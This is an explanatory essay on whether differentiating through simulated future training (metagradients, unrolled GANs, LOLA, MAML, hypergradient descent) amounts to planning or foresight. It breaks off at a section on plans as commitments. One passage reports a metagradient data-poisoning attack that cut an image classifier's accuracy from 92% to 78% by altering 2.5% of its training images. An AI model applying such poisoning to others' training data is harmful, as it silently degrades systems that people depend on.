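# Does differentiating through simulated future training count as planning or foresight?

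## How a training run can be differentiated

Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its numbers in many small steps. Some methods simulate several future steps, score the resulting model, and differentiate back through those steps to decide what to change now. On one view, this is planning with an exact model of the training process. On another, any foresight belongs to the engineers who chose the score and how far ahead to look. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) applied such a method to two competing networks and wrote that it lets one of them "see into the future", putting the phrase in quotation marks themselves. How far the phrase is justified depends on what the calculation does, and following it takes little more than school calculus.

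### Loss, gradient and the greedy step

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values of them. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains training to beginners as choosing a measure of the network's performance and using it in a feedback loop to improve that performance. The usual measure is a loss, L, a number that is high when the network performs badly and low when it performs well.

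The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss, provided the move is small. This gives the update rule of gradient descent, a method that *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) dates to Cauchy in 1847:

new weights = old weights − a × ∇L(old weights)

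The number a is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Practical training follows the same pattern with refinements, such as estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples or adding momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients.

A gradient descent step is greedy because its formula doesn't account for later steps. The gradient describes the loss only close to the current weights, where a small move d changes the loss by about ∇L · d. Of all moves of a given length, the one directly against the gradient lowers this approximation the most. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) derives gradient descent this way, as a greedy search. A learning rate can also be greedy. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) call a rate greedy-optimal if it gives the lowest expected loss after the next update.

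Greedy steps are not always a disadvantage. If the loss is a round bowl, with the same curvature in every direction, one gradient step at the right rate reaches the bottom. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a stretched bowl as a long, narrow valley where the gradient points mostly across the valley, so successive steps zig-zag between the walls instead of heading for the lowest point. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how stretched the bowl is. According to Wu and colleagues, most neural-network training is badly conditioned.

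### The inner loop and the outer loop

The update rule leaves open choices such as the learning rate, the starting weights, and how much each training example should count. An engineer can make these choices by hand, or a program can make them by running the training, scoring the result, adjusting the choices and running again. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) uses the standard names for this arrangement. The ordinary updates, which search for good weights while the other choices stay fixed, form the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts those other choices, which are called meta-parameters.

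The outer loop improves a score called the meta-objective. This is typically the expected loss after some number of updates, but it can differ from the loss that the inner loop reduces. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn how much weight to give each example in a large, noisy dataset. Their inner steps train the model on the weighted examples, and their outer steps adjust the example weights so that the trained model does better on a small, carefully curated set. They point out that any differentiable function of the final model would serve as the score.

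The horizon is the number of inner updates that the calculation passes through from the score back to the choice, and it affects which choice is best. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) derived the learning rates that minimise the loss after T updates for a simplified model trained on noisy data. For easier tasks, the best rate at update t is proportional to a power of (1 − t/T), with a further factor that depends on T. The best rate for the hundredth update therefore depends on whether training stops at the thousandth or the ten-thousandth. Too short a horizon can skew the choice badly.

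An outer loop can work by trial and error, without derivatives, but each training run then yields only one number, the final score. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams wrote in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) that such methods could not in general tune more than 10 to 20 meta-parameters effectively at the time. They differentiated the entire training run instead. For a small four-layer network, they tuned a separate learning rate for each combination of update, layer and parameter type. With 100 updates and two parameter types, this came to 800 meta-parameters.

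### Passing derivatives backward

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write a training run as a repeated equation:

s(t+1) = h(s(t), z)

Here s(t) is the state of training after t updates, which consists of the weights and anything else carried from one update to the next, such as momentum. The meta-parameters are z, and h performs one update. Strictly, h can vary with t because each update may use a different batch of data, but this doesn't affect what follows. The meta-objective is f(s(T)), where f is a function that scores the state after T updates.

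Unrolling means substituting this equation into itself. After two updates, s(2) = h(h(s(0), z), z), and the score is f(s(2)). For any number of updates, the score is still a composition of differentiable functions, and if the starting state is fixed, the score depends only on z. The chain rule therefore gives the derivative of the final score with respect to z, which is called the metagradient or, in some of the literature, the hypergradient.

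The efficient way to compute it runs from the end to the beginning. Let λ(t) stand for the derivative of the final score with respect to the state s(t): how much the score would change, per unit, if someone nudged the state at time t and let the remaining updates run on. At the end no updates remain, so

λ(T) = ∇f(s(T))

A nudge at an earlier time t can reach the score only through the next state, and the derivative ∂h/∂s tells how large it is on arrival there. Hence

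λ(t) = λ(t+1) · ∂h/∂s, with the derivative taken at s(t)

The meta-parameters, for their part, enter the updates directly. A small change in z pushes the next state by ∂h/∂z, and λ(t+1) converts that push into a change in the final score. Adding up the contributions of all the updates gives

metagradient = sum over t = 0, …, T−1 of λ(t+1) · ∂h/∂z, with the derivative taken at s(t)

This is backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, with training updates in place of the network's layers.

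In plain gradient descent, the update is s − a∇L(s), so ∂h/∂s is I − aH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. If every update has its own learning rate, each rate appears in only one update, and its entry in the metagradient is −λ(t+1) · ∇L(s(t)). With a horizon of one, λ(1) is the slope of the score immediately after the update, and the result is the greedy derivative. With a longer horizon, the calculation differs only in that λ(1) has been passed back through the later updates, each of which stretches or shrinks it according to the curvature.

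Data weights work the same way. Raising the weight on one training example moves the state a little further against that example's gradient, and the metagradient indicates that the weight should increase if this shift leads to a better score after the remaining updates.

The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, so the run must finish first, and the computer must store its states or recompute them. Engstrom and colleagues reduced this storage and recomputation enough to handle models with billions of parameters. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes another method, which computes the same derivative while training runs. At every update, this method also updates ds(t)/dz, the sensitivity of the current state to the meta-parameters. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but its computing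 time grows with the number of meta-parameters.

A derivative is accurate only for small changes, so in the simplest scheme the outer loop moves z a short distance against the metagradient, reruns the inner loop from the start, and repeats.

### Two updates worked by hand

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(10x² + y²)

The loss surface in this example is a valley with curvature 10 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, and its minimum is zero, at x = y = 0. Training starts at x = y = 1, where the loss is 5.5, and consists of two updates of plain gradient descent. Their learning rates, a1 and a2, are the meta-parameters. The meta-objective is the loss after the second update, so the horizon is two.

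The gradient is (10x, y). An update at rate a therefore multiplies x by (1 − 10a) and y by (1 − a), and after both updates

x = (1 − 10a1)(1 − 10a2) and y = (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

The greedy choice of a1 minimises the loss after the first update alone. The derivative of that loss with respect to a1 is 1001a1 − 101, which is zero at a1 = 0.1009. The update leaves x at about −0.0090 and y at 0.8991, with a loss of 0.4046. The greedy choice for the second update is a2 = 0.918, which leaves x and y both at 0.0736 and the loss at about 0.030. The point is now back on the line x = y, where it began, but closer to the minimum. Each further pair of greedy updates would repeat this pattern, cutting the loss by a factor of about 185 but never to zero.

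With a1 = 0.1 and a2 = 1 instead, the first update brings x to zero and y to 0.9, for a loss of 0.4050, slightly worse than the greedy result. The second update brings y to zero as well, reducing the loss to zero.

| Learning rates | Loss after first update | Loss after second update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1009, then 0.918 (greedy) | 0.4046 | 0.030 |
| 0.1, then 1 | 0.4050 | 0 |
| 1, then 0.1 | 405 | 0 |
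| 2/11 both times | 3.68 | 2.46 |

The metagradient at the greedy schedule shows how to get from the first row to the second. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss at the end, λ(2) = (0.7356, 0.0736). The second update multiplies x by −8.18 and y by 0.082, so passing back through it gives λ(1) = (−6.019, 0.006). The gradient at the start is (10, 1), so the derivative of the final loss with respect to a1 is −λ(1) · (10, 1) = 60.19 − 0.006, or about +60. Because this is positive, lowering a1 lowers the final loss.

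The greedy calculation replaces λ(1) with the slope straight after the first update, (−0.0899, 0.8991). The terms −0.0899 × 10 and 0.8991 × 1 cancel, so the derivative is zero and, by that measure, a1 needs no change. The two results differ because the greedy calculation leaves out how the second update changes the errors remaining after the first. The second update removes 92% of the large error in y, but it makes the tiny error in x eight times larger and reverses its sign, so over two updates it is more useful to remove the error in x early.

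A single outer step with a step size of 0.00001 and a metagradient of 60 lowers a1 from 0.1009 to 0.1003, which reduces the final loss from 0.030 to below 0.006. The derivative for a2 is zero at the greedy schedule because the second update is the last one within this horizon, so the greedy choice of a2 is optimal. Once a1 changes, the derivative for a2 is no longer zero, and further outer steps move (a1, a2) towards (0.1, 1).

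The schedule in the third row of the table reaches zero loss only after a large increase. A learning rate of 1 brings y to zero at once but moves x to −9, raising the loss from 5.5 to 405. A rate of 0.1 then brings x to zero. Anyone who judged the schedule after one update would reject it. The order of the two rates doesn't affect the end result because the loss is quadratic and the two multiplications commute. Milder versions of this occur in practice. When Wu and colleagues optimised schedules on a quadratic with noisy gradients, they had to cap the learning rate because the optimised schedule otherwise let the loss grow very large for a time. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, found that many of the best schedules for a linear regression problem let the loss rise before it falls. Their explanation is that rates too high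 to be stable for long make faster progress along directions of low curvature, and lower rates can later reverse the increase in loss.

The metagradient also gives only local information. If the outer loop starts from two equal rates, the two derivatives are equal, because swapping a1 and a2 leaves the final loss unchanged. The rates then move together and never separate, so the outer loop can't reach either of the two perfect schedules, which need unequal rates. The best it can reach is a rate of about 0.119 for both updates, with a final loss of 0.31, ten times that of the greedy schedule.

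Noise can make learning rates that start out equal become different. Naganuma and colleagues used the same technique on their regression problem, with 1,000 updates and a separate rate for each, starting from a constant schedule. The rates soon differed because random sampling of the data made their order matter. After about 300 outer steps, the schedule had settled into a fairly flat shape for most of the run, with a sharp drop at the end. Good schedules often lie close to ones that make training diverge, where the metagradient is useless, so whenever the final loss went above 10, they multiplied every rate by 0.3 instead of taking a gradient step.

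The advantage of choosing steps jointly was known before metagradients and does not depend on them. The last row of the table uses the textbook constant rate, which gives the best guarantee for a single update when all one knows is that the curvature lies between 1 and 10. *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) stresses that the best rate for one update is not the best rate to repeat. It recalls that Young showed this for quadratic losses in 1953, using only algebra, by finding the sequence of unequal rates that gives the best guarantee. The algebra is easy in the two-weight example because there are only two curvatures and each rate can cancel one of them. The gain is smaller for the wider class of convex losses. With curvature between 1 and 4, repeating the best single rate multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.6 per update in the worst case, while alternating between 1/3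 and 1/2 lowers the average factor to about 0.577. The order of the rates also matters in this wider class. *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023), by the same two mathematicians, notes that one of its two-step schedules no longer guarantees any progress when reversed, and it calls analyses that treat each update separately "provably too shortsighted" to explain such gains.

The greedy method does worse in the example partly because it can choose only the learning rate. Wu and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss without noise, greedily choosing both the learning rate and the momentum at every update is as good as any schedule of the two. The greedy method too would reach zero on the second update here if it could also choose the momentum.

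With plain gradient descent, though, the best value of a1 depends on what the second update will do to the errors left by the first. The metagradient for a1 includes that dependence, so the second update's effect influences the choice of a1. Whether this counts as planning depends on how planning is defined.

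## Which methods look ahead and which look back

In the two-weight example, the outer loop could run both updates, differentiate through them, and then go back and change the first learning rate. A training run in progress can't go back, because its current weights already depend on every earlier step. Engineers deal with this in four main ways, all of which use the chain rule. The methods differ in which updates they differentiate through, what the computer discards afterwards, and whether those updates come before or after the change made using the derivative.

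| Arrangement | Updates in the derivative | What the computer discards | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate and discard | Possible next updates of another network or agent | The simulated updates | The current weights, before the other side's real update |
| Run and restart | A whole training run, or most of one | The trained model | Settings for the next run, which starts from the beginning |
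| Rehearse on known tasks | Short bouts of learning on tasks already in hand | The adapted weights | The starting weights for learning on new tasks |
| Adjust afterwards | The update just taken | Nothing | The setting for the next update |

### Simulating a reaction and discarding it

Metz and colleagues trained two competing networks, which together form a generative adversarial network. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image comes from the real data. A score f(u, v) depends on the generator's weights u and the discriminator's weights v. Training alternates between updating v to raise the score and updating u to lower it.

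Mode collapse is a common failure in which the generator produces only one image or a small set of similar ones. Metz and colleagues trace it to the greedy step. Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so each ordinary generator update is a partial collapse towards that image. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle can repeat forever.

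Their remedy is to simulate K discriminator updates before each generator update, with the generator fixed. If v(K) stands for the discriminator's weights at the end of the simulation, the generator's new objective is

f_K(u, v) = f(u, v(K))

The simulated discriminator trains on the generator's images, so v(K) depends on u. In the terms of the previous section, the discriminator's simulated updates are the inner loop, the generator's weights are the meta-parameters, and K is the horizon. The chain rule gives the metagradient in two parts:

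df_K/du = ∂f/∂u + ∂f/∂v(K) · dv(K)/du

The first term treats the later discriminator as fixed. The second, extra term accounts for the discriminator's reaction, meaning how v(K) would differ if the generator changed and how that difference would affect the score. If the generator starts to concentrate on one image, the simulated discriminator learns to reject that image, and the second term pushes the generator away from it. The phrase "see into the future" refers to this extra information. Metz and colleagues gave it only to the generator, partly because the discriminator is more often the stronger of the two. The real discriminator takes an ordinary step from v that does not depend on the simulation.

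One test used colour images made by stacking three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The researchers drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. The table gives the average counts.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No simulated steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
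| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Metz and colleagues deliberately used small networks, because networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without any simulation. With the half-size discriminator, looking one simulated step ahead covered fewer combinations than not looking ahead (523.6 against 628.0). That difference could be chance, because the standard errors are about 56 and 141. But in a second test, which compared the colours of generated digits with those in the data, one step also did worse than none at all three network sizes, while five steps did better. Metz and colleagues suspect that a single step makes the two networks oscillate.

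These gains could come from a better discriminator rather than from anticipation, since ten more updates often improve a discriminator. Metz and colleagues think that the simulation in effect gives a weak discriminator more capacity. They tested this on a simple dataset of eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. They kept the later discriminator but blocked the derivative through its updates, which removes the second term and leaves the first. Training first became stable at three simulated steps with or without the second term, probably because the discriminator was almost at its optimum, where small changes in its weights barely affect the score and the second term is close to zero. When they let the generator take five updates for each discriminator update, so that the discriminator lagged behind, training needed five simulated steps to become stable with both terms and ten with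 only the first. The benefit therefore comes partly from a better-trained discriminator and partly from the derivative through its updates.

On the same dataset, they also tried looking back by training the generator against a group of earlier discriminators, hoping to make training more stable. Using the most recent discriminators brought no visible improvement, and using ones spaced further apart in time made training less stable.

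Of the four arrangements, simulate and discard comes closest to foresight. The derivative passes through updates that have not happened, and it changes the generator before the discriminator's real update. However, the simulation includes the discriminator's reaction but none of the generator's later updates, so it does not predict the course of training as a whole. Metz and colleagues suggest simulating a sequence of updates to both networks as a possible extension.

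### Influencing another learner

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, applied the idea to games between two learning agents, with a horizon of one. Their rule is known as LOLA, after the paper's title. Suppose that the first agent's policy has parameters p and the second agent's has parameters q, and let V1(p, q) and V2(p, q) be the total rewards that the two can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves p up the slope of V1. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary gradient step of its own, and it improves V1 as it would stand after that step. The rule is

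change in p = δ∇pV1 + δη(∇qV1 · ∇p∇qV2)

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary gradient step. In the second, ∇p∇qV2 describes how a change in p would alter the other agent's next step, and ∇qV1 describes how much the first agent gains or loses when q moves. Their product therefore favours changes in p that lead the other agent to learn something useful to the first.

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent loses nothing and the other loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At the end of training, across 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected, with an average reward of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06.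 LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, to make its prediction. In a more complex game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, around 80% of the coins they picked up were of their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to around 60%. Ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour.

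A learner can use a prediction of another learner's next step to prepare for that step or to influence it. Foerster and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser only prepares for the step, and they regard the derivative through the other agent's step as crucial for tit-for-tat. Their own rule, LOLA, only influences the step, because they dropped the term that adapts p to the prediction. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA can push two agents away from an equilibrium even when their parameters are already optimal, and it restores the dropped term as a key part of a more stable method. Likewise, the first term of the unrolled objective adapts the generator to the later discriminator, and the second accounts for the generator's influence on that discriminator.

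LOLA's prediction is also wrong when both agents use LOLA, since each expects an ordinary step from the other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for the other's attempt to do the same. Correcting the assumption lowered both agents' scores in the one test that Foerster and colleagues ran. An agent that correctly expected a LOLA opponent scored −1.17 per round and its opponent −1.14, whereas two plain LOLA agents scored −1.04 each.

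*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents built on large language models can steer each other's learning through interaction alone. Its method is model-free, so it has no simulated update to differentiate. LOLA resembles foresight because it bases a present choice on a predicted reaction, but this method shows that similar influence can come from trial and error.

### Running to the end and starting again

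The second arrangement simulates nothing beyond ordinary training. Training restarts from the beginning after every outer step, as in the simplest scheme of the previous section. Maclaurin and colleagues credit earlier researchers, including Bengio, with proposing this use of derivatives. According to Metz and colleagues, the version by Maclaurin and colleagues was the first to work on deep networks. It typically took 50 outer steps.

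Their optimised learning-rate schedule began with large steps only in the top layer of the network, then took larger steps in the first layer, and reduced the steps in every layer over the last ten updates. They used a new random seed for each run, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, because they wanted a schedule that would also work for runs they had not yet tried.

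Engstrom and colleagues got their most striking result with metagradients in data selection. The DataComp competition provides a large pool of captioned images from the internet and a fixed training procedure, and entrants choose which examples to train on. Engstrom and colleagues start with a random selection. Their outer loop trains a model and computes, for each example in the pool, whether giving that example slightly more weight would raise or lower the loss on a target set. It then picks a random fraction of the examples, adds or removes one copy of each according to the sign of its derivative, and trains again from scratch. In the small version of the competition, this method averaged 0.22 over 38 benchmarks. The best earlier entry averaged 0.18, and training on the whole pool gave 0.13.

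The gains were smaller in choosing examples to teach a two-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. There were also signs of overfitting, as might be expected when about 270,000 examples are weighted using only a handful of target questions.

The same procedure can make a model worse. Engstrom and colleagues altered 2.5% of an image classifier's training images to raise its loss, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team optimised the images on a training procedure modified to make the metagradients usable, but the images also lowered accuracy under a standard procedure, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

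To tune the learning rate, the researchers started with a flat schedule and took 50 outer steps. The result matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a conventional search. They note that this comparison favors their method, because a conventional search can try many schedules at once, while the outer steps must run one after another. They advise against using metagradients to tune a few well-understood settings like these.

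In this arrangement, the metagradient becomes available only after every update in the run is over. It is hindsight for that run, whose trained model is no longer needed. But the new settings take effect at the start of the next run, where the old updates stand in for updates still to come. Similarly, a theater company that rehearses a play, notes what went wrong in the last act and changes the first act in response is preparing for a later performance. The preparation helps to the extent that the next run resembles the previous one, and the attack on the standard training procedure shows that the resemblance need not be perfect.

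One could also call everything before the final run a simulation, and then the arrangement looks more like simulate and discard. The remaining difference is that unrolled training starts each simulation from the current state of a run that is about to continue. When each run restarts from the beginning, no process is under way during the simulation, and nobody has to act before it ends.

### Rehearsing on known tasks

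Maclaurin and colleagues deliberately did not optimise one meta-parameter, the starting weights, "due to philosophical vertigo". They noted that optimising these blurs the distinction between learning and learning to learn. If all the inner learning rates were zero, the outer loop would be ordinary training on the data used to compute the score.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, made the starting weights the whole point. Their method, MAML, looks for weights w from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few updates. For each task i in a collection, the inner loop takes a step on a few examples:

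w(i) = w − α∇L_i(w)

The outer loop then tests the adapted weights w(i) on fresh examples of the same task and changes w to lower the sum of the losses L_i(w(i)) over the tasks. It does not matter how well w itself performs. The computer discards the adapted weights and draws more tasks. After training, the model is usually given new tasks. Finn and colleagues reported the best results of the time on two tests in which a model must learn to recognise new kinds of image from very few examples.

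A recent application makes it possible to measure what the look through the later updates contributes. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a language model keep training while it reads. The model predicts each token, or fragment of text, from what came before, and a gradient step on the error stores some information about the text in the weights. If W(0) denotes the starting weights and ℓ_t the loss on token t, reading the text produces a sequence of weights W(1), W(2) and so on. Tandon and colleagues compared two ways of choosing W(0):

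with regard to later updates: minimise the average of ℓ_t(W(t−1))

without regard to later updates: minimise the average of ℓ_t(W(0))

Ordinary training scores every prediction as if the weights would never change. Differentiating through simulated future training scores each prediction with the weights the model will actually have at that point, so the derivative has to pass through all the updates in between. Once the model starts reading a new text, both methods work the same way.

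The comparison used a simplified model without attention, the mechanism by which language models normally refer back to earlier text. Without updates, this model can predict the next token only from the one before it. Updating the weights during reading helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the starting weights were chosen to suit the later updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. The two versions differ only in the outer objective, so the difference in results is unusually clean evidence that differentiating through later updates can matter a great deal.

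The full method combines this training with attention over a limited window. At three billion parameters, its advantage over full attention held up as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, where it was also 2.7 times faster at processing the text. It was poor at recalling exact details, because updating the weights compresses the text and loses what seems irrelevant. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, the model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and their model 6%. Computing gradients through gradients also made training 3.4 times slower than with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

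The method predicted tokens better than full attention did even within the first thousand, before any update had taken place, which complicates the comparison with foresight. At that stage the two models carry out the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues offer the intuitive explanation that an ordinary model's weights must suit every token to come, whereas their model's weights need to suit only the present stretch of text, since later updates will supply new weights for later stretches. If that is right, differentiating through later updates produced starting weights that predict early tokens better because they are less prepared for distant ones. In use, the model takes one greedy step after another without looking ahead. All the differentiation through later steps took place beforehand, on other texts.

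Researchers have since adapted the same scheme to other kinds of temporary learning. In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) compute and store a gradient for every document in a collection. When a question comes in, the system applies the gradients of the relevant documents to the model, answers, and restores the original weights. A gradient that only helps a model reproduce a document has limited use in answering questions about it, so the outer loop trains the starting weights and step sizes to make a gradient step on the documents improve the model's answers when the documents are not in its prompt. With a one-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 59.2 over nine datasets, compared with 53.5 for a version fine-tuned to answer with the documents in its prompt. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) temporarily updates a model on a set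 of reasoning attempts at a problem, and its outer loop scores the final solution that the updated model writes.

In MAML and its successors, the derivative has the same form as in unrolled adversarial training, because the inner updates depend on the weights that the outer loop changes. But these methods choose starting weights for later learning, on tasks or texts that the computer has not simulated. They prepare for those by training on similar ones, so this is also a rehearsal. It is more general than the repeated runs of Maclaurin and colleagues, because the starting weights have to work for new jobs, while a restarted run usually repeats the same job with better settings.

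### Adjusting the next step after the last one

The methods so far either act before the real updates happen or start again. Online hypergradient descent does neither. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, tune the learning rate while a single run continues, and they never repeat a step. Let a(t) be the rate that took the weights from s(t−1) to s(t). The next rate is

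a(t+1) = a(t) + β ∇L(s(t)) · ∇L(s(t−1))

where β is a small positive number. If the last two gradients point in similar directions, the previous step was too short and the rate goes up. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot and the rate comes down. The computer only has to keep one old gradient and multiply it with the new one.

Baydin and colleagues explain that they want a learning rate that gives a low loss after the next step, but the next point cannot be computed until the rate is chosen. They assume that the best rate changes little from one step to the next, so they use the derivative for the previous step instead.

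That assumption fails in the two-weight example. After a first step at the greedy rate of 0.1009, the product of the old and new gradients is zero, so the rule keeps that rate for the second step, whatever the value of β. The loss after the second step is then about 0.327, compared with 0.030 for the greedy second step. The zero product correctly shows that the first rate was the best one for the first step, but it gives no information about the best rate for the second, because the remaining errors lie in a different direction.

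In long runs, conditions usually change more slowly. Baydin and colleagues trained image classifiers from six initial learning rates between 0.1 and 0.000001, and in each case their rule brought the loss closer to what a well-tuned rate would have achieved. Almeida and others had already published the method in 1998, as Baydin and colleagues acknowledge. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) describes how later researchers obtained convergence guarantees by treating the method as online gradient descent, in which each adjustment responds to a loss already incurred.

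The product of the two gradients, with its sign reversed, is the metagradient with a horizon of one from the previous section. An engineer could use it to change the first learning rate and run the step again, which would be a rehearsal. Baydin and colleagues use the same derivative in hindsight, to change the second learning rate and carry on. Any prediction in their method is just the assumption that the next step will resemble the last. So knowing that a method differentiates through training updates isn't enough to tell whether it involves foresight.

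### Looking back over a longer stretch

Some methods fall between restarting and adjusting afterwards. The forward method of Franceschi and colleagues lets an engineer change a setting in the middle of a run, based on everything since the run began. The data weighting method of Driss and colleagues mixes the two approaches in a more elaborate way, dividing a run into as many as 20 segments. After each segment, the computer differentiates back through it and updates the rule that assigns weights to training examples. Training then continues from the same point with the new rule. At the end of the run, the model returns to its initial parameters, and another run begins with the updated rule.

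Updating the rule is hindsight within a run, because the new rule cannot affect the segment that produced it, but it is a rehearsal when a later run uses the result. The rule can also be used after those runs on new data, because it calculates an example's weight from the example's features. Driss and colleagues learn weights on a small model and use them to train a much larger one.

They tested the method on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. On held-out questions in mathematics, science and coding, the learned weights gave a 15% lower loss than equal weights. Performance fell significantly when they cut the run into segments of only one or a few updates each, and they think this may partly explain why some earlier attempts at learning data weights had disappointing results.

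A long horizon therefore helped here even though every update in the derivative had already taken place. Metz and colleagues also found that five or ten steps worked better than one in adversarial networks, where the steps lay ahead. Since a long horizon can help whether the updates lie in the past or the future, it is not by itself evidence of foresight. The updates that Metz and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues simulate are better candidates for foresight because they come after the choice that the derivative changes.

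## What planning and foresight require

Computer scientists and philosophers mean different things by "planning". The standard reinforcement learning textbook defines it very broadly, a later framework distinguishes it more sharply from learning, and the philosopher Michael Bratman treats plans as commitments.

### From a model to a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards how to act. A state describes the agent's current situation, an action changes the state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Sutton and Barto define planning in their textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* as any computational process that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy". They define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions.

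On this view, planning and learning can use the same update rule, but learning applies it to real experience and planning applies it to experience simulated by a model. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with programs that search for the quickest way through a small maze. A program that learned only from its real moves needed about 25 trips to get close to the best route. One that also made five simulated updates after every real move needed about five trips, and one that made 50 needed three.

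Unrolled training fits this definition well. The code for the inner updates serves as the model, and the outer loop uses it to improve a choice. Even the backward pass resembles textbook planning. Sutton and Barto's planning methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the reward that will follow from it, by working back from later states. In an unrolled run, the value of a training state is the final score that the remaining updates would produce from there:

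V_t(s) = V_{t+1}(h(s, z)), with V_T(s) = f(s)

Differentiating this equation with respect to s gives the rule for λ(t) from the first section. The metagradient calculation therefore passes back the derivatives of the values, whereas Sutton and Barto's methods pass back the values themselves.

However, the definition sets no minimum horizon, so it comes close to including ordinary gradient descent. The slope of the loss is a prediction, and the training program uses it to improve the weights. If the weights determine how a robot or a game-playing program acts, every greedy step is planning with a horizon of one. McGill University's *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, similarly describes heuristic search, a family of planning methods, as a greedy policy that looks further ahead. Meeting the broad definition is therefore weak evidence that a method looks far ahead.

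### Reversible access and local solutions

In *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2022) wanted to define the two fields specifically enough to tell them apart. They consider problems expressed as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. They say a program has "reversible access to the MDP dynamics" if it can query the result of any action in any state, in any order, so it can return to the same state and try something else. Without such access, it has to continue from wherever its last action led, as people do in the real world, or start again from an initial state.

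Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access, but they don't regard a model as enough for planning. The solution must also be local, meaning that the program stores it temporarily and for only some of the states. If the program permanently stores a solution for all states, they call the method reinforcement learning, or model-based reinforcement learning if it also uses a model. By this standard, even AlphaZero, which is known for its game-tree search, is model-based reinforcement learning.

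A training run exists in a computer's memory, so a program can save its state, run ahead, reload the saved state and try another setting. Unrolled adversarial training does this at every generator update. Its solution is also local, because it computes one adjustment for the current pair of networks and starts over with the next pair. It therefore counts as planning if we accept training as an MDP in which the state is the two networks' weights and the action is the change to the generator.

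The other arrangements fit less well. When Maclaurin and colleagues tune a learning-rate schedule, they restart training from the beginning on each attempt. The schedule is local because it covers only one kind of run, but it is also permanent because the engineers keep it. MAML's starting weights are also permanent and have to serve a whole family of tasks, so MAML is closer to model-based reinforcement learning. Online hypergradient descent never returns to an earlier state and has no model in this sense.

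### Plans as commitments

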